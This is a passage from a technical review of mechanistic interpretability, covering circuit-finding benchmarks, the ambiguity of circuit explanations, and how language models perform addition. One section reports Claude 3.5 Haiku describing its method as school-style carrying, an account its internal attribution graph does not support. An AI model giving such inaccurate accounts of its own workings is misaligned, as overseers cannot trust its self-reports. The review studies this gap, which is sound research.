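Finding the right edges is also only part of the job. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language model agents 84 of the planted circuits and asked what each part did. The agents could inspect activations, propose a hypothesis, write code to test it by intervention, and try again if it failed. Four models took part, and newer ones have come out since:

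| Model | Right type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right overall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

There were only five types of role, and always guessing the most common one would have scored 44%. Description quality is the more demanding measure, and even the best agents got only a little over half the available credit for it. The overall task is easier because the agents also saw example inputs and outputs, which are often enough to guess what a program does without looking inside. The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses. They made more mistakes in testing those hypotheses, through incomplete plans or faulty code.

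### A benchmark without an answer key

For larger models, the main common test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025). It covers four tasks and five models, and tests finding circuits and finding variables separately. Gradient-based methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better there than ordinary neurons.

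Since nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, the benchmark has to score a circuit by its faithfulness, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. It scores a variable by whether swapping it changes the model's behaviour as expected. The results help compare methods under the same conditions, but they have the weaknesses of both measures.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several circuit searches improved results, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Both techniques seem likely to reduce noise whatever the true circuit is. For finding variables, the big improvements came from non-linear methods. These improvements are harder to judge, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing. A higher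 score could mean that non-linear methods find variables that linear ones miss, or that they supply more of the algorithm themselves.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs thirteen circuit search methods through a common interface. The software reports six diagnostics instead of a single score because a circuit's score depends on the ablation used.

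### Whether planted circuits resemble learned ones

A method may do well on planted circuits because they are unusually easy. Lindner and colleagues raise this objection to their own compiler. Its models keep variables on separate axes and fit the way researchers already think about transformers. Many circuits in language models only make some words a little more likely, and the compiler can't express circuits of this kind. The team recommends treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

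InterpBench partly addresses the objection. Its models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and ACDC's behavior on them is closer to its behavior on normally trained networks than its behavior on compiled networks is. But each model performs only one small task, whereas a language model has to fit a vast number of tasks into the same weights. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models have too few features.

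They suggest that a method which fails on their networks won't be faithful on large ones. I put less weight on such failures because the gradients are unusually small. Lindner and colleagues also mention that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. Planted circuits are most useful when the reason a method fails clearly applies to real models too, such as when a search ignores parts whose effects cancel.

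Even with more realistic training, another difficulty would remain, because planting an algorithm ensures that one explanation fits the network but doesn't rule out others that fit equally well.

### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for those other explanations by brute force. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then counted everything that passed the usual tests:

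| What they counted | What it had to do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Give the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network deleted | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit | Assign every neuron a logic gate that fits its activations | 535.8 on average |
| Mappings for two chosen algorithms | Reach an IIA of 100%, without being just a narrower version of another mapping | 159 |

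The circuits have about 45,500 interpretations in total. Both of the chosen algorithms had perfect mappings, so on this evidence the network implements both, each in several places.

The search for interpretations goes through a circuit layer by layer and splits each neuron's activations into "0" and "1" at some threshold. It then looks for a gate, such as AND or OR, that would produce each neuron's labels from the labels of the neurons before it.

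We can do this by hand for the smaller XOR network with the neurons h₁ and h₂. h₁ equals the number of inputs that are on, so a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it is an AND gate. h₁ must then be an OR gate, because two AND gates could not distinguish no inputs on from one input on, and these cases need different outputs. The output could be "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ differs from h₂". These disagree only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which no input produces, so the search would count two interpretations.

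Patching can distinguish "h₁ and not h₂" from "h₁ differs from h₂". If we take h₁ from a run with no inputs on and h₂ from a run with both on, the output is ReLU(0 − 2) = 0, which only the first description predicts.

Much of the huge count seems to come from ambiguities of this kind. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. These interpretations use only six sets of thresholds. Within each set, they differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur. Interventions could produce some of those combinations and rule out many of the interpretations.

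The algorithms also differ less than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and four had perfect mappings. One is "A or B, and not both". Another is the same formula on the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped in both intermediate variables. The remaining two check "A or B" a second time, and they also differ from each other only in their swapped labels. But a real disagreement remains, because two different neurons can each serve as "A or B", with an IIA of 100% either way.

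So the network has several seriously different explanations that the standard tests don't distinguish, though I don't think it has tens of thousands.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 interpreted circuits and 8 mappings. With five neurons in each, it had 910,000 interpreted circuits and 3,700 mappings. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

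By contrast, training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts. They fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. The drop fits the researchers' expectation that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can replace one another.

Language models are much larger than these networks and also do far more. The trends for these two differences run in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which would have the larger effect.

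Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these also works when attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209. However, the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks, with three neurons per layer. The result shows that a larger network can also have many working circuits, but it is weak evidence about how their number grows with scale.

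### Toys, simplicity and prediction

Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently from these toy systems, but say that anyone who believes this should show why the problem would go away. In language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 different circuits for copying that mostly seemed to share one mechanism. This partly supports the worry, because the searches did return many circuits, but it also suggests that counting circuits exaggerates how many different mechanisms there are.

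Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. This rules out two of the four XOR formulas, which repeat a check. But it doesn't settle which of two neurons is the "A or B" neuron, because the two accounts are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

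Judging explanations by their predictions, as Geiger and colleagues did to argue against contrived alignment maps, is more promising. XOR is a worst case for this standard because it has only four inputs, which leaves almost no new cases for testing an explanation. But even for XOR, we can still use an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the network, as the patch above shows.

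A stricter rule about what an explanation can leave out would also help. Méloux and colleagues counted any circuit that worked alone, regardless of what the rest of the network was doing. They suggest that an explanation should also give causal grounds for what it omits. Gupta and colleagues' second penalty enforces something close to this during training by requiring that swaps outside the circuit have no effect. Such a test would reject any of the 85 circuits that leaves out a part whose activity changes the answer.

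Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behavior could accept any explanation that works.

I find the physics comparison misleading for many of these cases. Two explanations that place "A or B" in different neurons can imply different results if someone deletes one of those neurons, so they aren't two descriptions of the same facts. It is reasonable to ignore the difference when it doesn't affect the task. But anyone who says that the network gets its answer by particular steps in particular neurons is making a claim that the other explanation contradicts.

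### The dead salmon test

In 2025, the same group also proposed testing interpretability findings against random networks, under the name "dead salmons". The name refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Without a proper correction for the thousands of comparisons, the analysis showed "active" regions in the salmon's brain.

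The equivalent for a neural network is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. One control is better than none, but several give a baseline. If a trained network were no different from 99 random ones, it would score higher than all of them at most one time in 100. The controls must go through every step, including any search for the best layer or the best of several runs, because those choices can raise the score by themselves.

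Such controls have already changed how researchers interpret some results, including the description scores of autoencoder features and the matches that flexible alignment maps produce.

The choice of control determines what it can show. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These networks really do compute the gate, so this isn't a false discovery like the salmon's, but it shows that the ambiguity doesn't come from training. If the claim is that a model has learned a variable for a particular task, random weights are too easy a comparison. A network trained on something else would be a better control, because it would have the rich internal structure that training produces but wouldn't be expected to contain that variable.

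## Evidence from large language models: how they add two numbers

Language models learn ordinary addition while training to predict text, and researchers have described their method in three ways. In 2024, one group found neurons that each follow a simple rule about the numbers. In 2025, a second group found that models represent numbers as points on a helix, and a third, at Anthropic, traced parallel paths that compute the answer's rough size and its last digit. Research from 2026 suggests that the neurons and the helix are largely two descriptions of the same mechanism.

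### One simple rule per neuron

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. These models represent each number up to some limit as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and its answer is one. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token's position, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a probe could extract the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards.

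With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average value, faithfulness was 0.96, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. This score is based on the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, not on the percentage of answers the circuit got right, so a circuit can score well even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers and found that many follow a recognisable rule. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, and their output is often used by later layers instead of directly raising an answer's logit.

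Several such rules together can give the answer, though none does alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 130 to 160, and a third favours results ending in 8. The only result that all three favour is 158.

An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped with the rule's prompts by at least 60%. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model.

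Ablation experiments support these rules. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a particular prompt brought accuracy close to zero, a much larger drop than from removing other important neurons at random. Llama3-8B's mistakes were harder to explain. Prompts it got wrong had more neurons whose rules matched than prompts it got right, though these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

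Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Whether the mechanism is an algorithm depends on the definition, because many rules that run in parallel and have their outputs summed are also a set of variables and steps. The evidence does count against the models using a single procedure, such as column addition, that would work equally well for every pair of numbers.

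### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In the activations for a number a, they found a component that grows in a straight line with a and several that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole pattern a generalised helix:

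helix(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector of activations. To add two numbers, the model could add their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles in degrees are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
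| 5 | 72 | 288 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216 | 324 | 180 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95, or 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so the circles with shorter periods help separate them, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 occupy the same place on every circle and only the straight-line component separates them.

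To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and patched in the activations for a different first number. In GPT-J, patching the full activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Patching only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so flexibility alone does not explain why the helix works. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the model probably uses structure that the helix leaves out.

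In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1% of the neurons and fixed the rest at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs of the kept neurons with values from fitted waves, the model retained about 75% of its performance.

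Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from the helix for a + b that all three models use the clock algorithm. This inference is the weakest part of the argument, because the pizza algorithm also ends with a signal for a + b on a circle. They suspect that the models multiply sines and cosines, but they could not isolate this step. The helix for a + b also had a smaller effect in Llama than in the other two models. They suggest this is because Llama uses a different kind of MLP layer.

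### How to build an attribution graph

Both of these groups chose addition in advance and looked for parts that matter for it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from a single prompt and trace which features led to the next token, without proposing an algorithm first. Their diagram of these influences is an attribution graph, and they build it as follows:

1. **Train a transcoder.** They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
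2. **Replace the MLP layers.** The transcoder's predictions take the place of the real MLP outputs. This gives a replacement model with more readable parts.
3. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values from the original run.
4. **Calculate the links.** With these parts frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another, the link between them is 1.5.
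5. **Simplify.** An automatic step removes most of the nodes with little influence on the output. The researchers then group similar features by hand.
6. **Intervene in the original model.** They change a group of features and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph implies.

Without the corrections in step 3, the replacement is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. With the corrections, its output on the chosen prompt matches the original exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. For example, if an MLP layer outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term adds the missing 0.8 without explaining where it came from.

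Step 6 is essential because the replacement model might produce the same activations as the original model through a different computation, and we can detect this only by experimenting on the original.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the graph for 36 + 59, two paths run from the numbers to the answer.

The first path computes the rough size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The second path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

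The lookup feature is there because a unit that adds up its inputs cannot detect a sum in one step. Consider a feature that should be active only when two numbers add up to 5. Its input for x + y is p(x) + q(y), and

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To avoid this, an earlier layer has to recognise particular pairs.

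Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. That answer is consistent with the two paths, since it has the right tens digit and ends like 9 + 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The intervention also puts the model into an unnatural state, because the features never have negative activations in normal use.

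A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), provides a better test. It reports that the same lookup feature is active in many texts that are not explicitly sums. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" lookup feature with one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. The intervention produced the specific error that the account predicts, in a context far from the original prompt.

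### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They did not measure what share of Haiku's additions the two paths explain, so this result can't be compared numerically with the 0.96 for the neurons or the 86% for the helix.

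Freezing the attention patterns causes the clearest failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On multiple-choice questions, the graph omits the step in which the model identifies the right option. For 36 + 59, it shows information about both numbers at the last token but not how the attention heads selected it.

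Other gaps come from the transcoder. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter when something else has suppressed it.

A cross-layer transcoder can also change the number of steps in the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide the steps of an algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the merged graph may misrepresent the model in such cases.

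The links in a graph are moderately reliable. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for individual links than for long chains of them.

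Other groups can now run the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several re-implementations, including the Circuit Tracer library, which works with Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes another attempt to reproduce the method. Working software makes the addition result easier to check in open models, but does not confirm it.

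### Haiku's own account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, and no step that carries a 1.

Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where nearly all explanations presumably describe the school method. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which did not require its method to match those explanations.

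The answer was partly right, because the lookup feature does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. Haiku may also use a carry somewhere, since the graph is incomplete. But the answer left out the rough-size path, which interventions support, and described adding the tens digits exactly, for which the graph gives no evidence.

The more general problem is that Haiku would probably have given this answer whatever its mechanism was. A model's description of its algorithm is evidence for that algorithm only if a different algorithm would have led to a different description. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model to add in different known ways and comparing the copies' descriptions. Until a model passes such a test, its description is useful for generating hypotheses but should not count as confirming them.

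One exchange with one model from 2024 does not show that newer models are equally poor at describing their own workings.

### From August to February by way of 14

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle on which it represents the twelve months.

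Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where this happens. Just before MLP layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result instead, with an IIA of 100%. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

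They then patched between tasks. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, inserting the result for August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these patches gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none gave a month. The extra 100 is consistent with the helix, because 14 and 114 look the same in a patch that carries only the circles.

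Patching also showed where the model goes wrong on questions such as "twenty months after October", which it often fails. In 63% of patches from month questions it answered incorrectly, the inserted result was the correct sum (30 for the October example). In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write to the directions DAS had found for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero only reduced it to 86%. The model therefore depends on these neurons, whereas it hardly depended on the carry variable that Sutter and colleagues found. But the 28 neurons are only one step of the circuit, and both experiments left the rest of the model intact.

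The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron in a group contributes a vector, and only their sum points to the right position on the circle. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

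Llama's neurons can combine two numbers directly because they are gated, meaning that each multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by a function of another. For example, in questions about time, one neuron with period 5 has one sum that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. At 15:00 with six hours to add, both respond, and the resulting hour, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The argument that Haiku's features need a separate lookup step doesn't apply to such a neuron, because it doesn't simply add up its inputs.

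About 17 of the 28 neurons show this division of work in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In ordinary sums, both halves of every neuron respond to both numbers, so how they combine 36 and 59 is less clear. Feucht and colleagues also had to multiply the strength of the circles by 10 to steer the model's answers through them, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

### The same neurons in word problems and code

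In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the neuron account to other ways of posing a sum. In three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they ranked neurons separately for bare sums, word problems and Python code. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when more neurons were included. The shared neurons tended to follow the same type of rule in every format.

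Naganna and colleagues also looked at cases where a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

The overlap supports the idea of a shared circuit, but the repairs are weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. Many of these neurons raise the logit of the answer directly, so copying their activations from a successful run on the same numbers may insert the answer. If a model extracted the wrong numbers from a word problem and passed them to a working addition circuit, this patch would still correct the output.

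### Whether the three accounts conflict

Most of what one account describes has a counterpart in the others. For the answer 95:

| Property | Neurons | Helix | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 5 | a rule about remainders on division by 10 | half a turn on the circle with period 10 | a feature for sums ending in 5 |
| Is roughly 90 to 100 | a rule about a range of results | the line and the circle with period 100 | a feature for sums near 92 |
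| Starts with 9 | a rule about digits | no short description with four periods | a feature for numbers from 90 to 99 |

Ameisen and colleagues think their graph broadly agrees with the bag of heuristics, but they add that the heuristics feed into one another in an orderly way. They regard the helix as a complementary description that starts from representations instead of steps. The neuron with period 5 in Llama shows how close the descriptions can be. Its inputs make it look like a lookup-table entry, and its output is an arrow on one of the helix's circles.

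The accounts disagree about the last row of the table. Enough waves can describe any pattern, including "starts with 9", but the helix's four periods cannot describe that pattern exactly. If such features contribute independently to the answer, the helix is an incomplete explanation. The fitted waves in GPT-J preserved only about 75% of the neurons' performance, which could mean that something else matters or that the fits were imperfect.

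The three descriptions also come from different models. Nobody has yet compared all three in one model on the same sums, and outsiders would have to use an open model to do so because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Even the studies from 2026 used Llama models from 2024, so they provide no direct evidence about how the leading models of 2026 add.

Many obvious experiments would not distinguish between the three accounts. Suppose a model computes 36 + 59, and researchers set the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 to their values for 68. The helix account predicts 98, as do the other two, because the last digit should change to 8 while the rough size stays the same.

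The reverse swap would be more informative. Researchers would keep the line and all the circles at their values for 95 and replace everything else in the layer's output with its values for 68. If the helix is complete, the answer should stay 95. If rules such as "starts with 9" matter separately, the model should become less confident in 95 or its answer should move towards the sixties.

A second experiment could distinguish a lookup table from a rotation. Removing a table entry for 6 and 9 should damage only sums of numbers ending in those digits. Removing one of several neurons that jointly produce a rotation should shift the result for many pairs of digits, in a pattern that repeats with the neuron's period.
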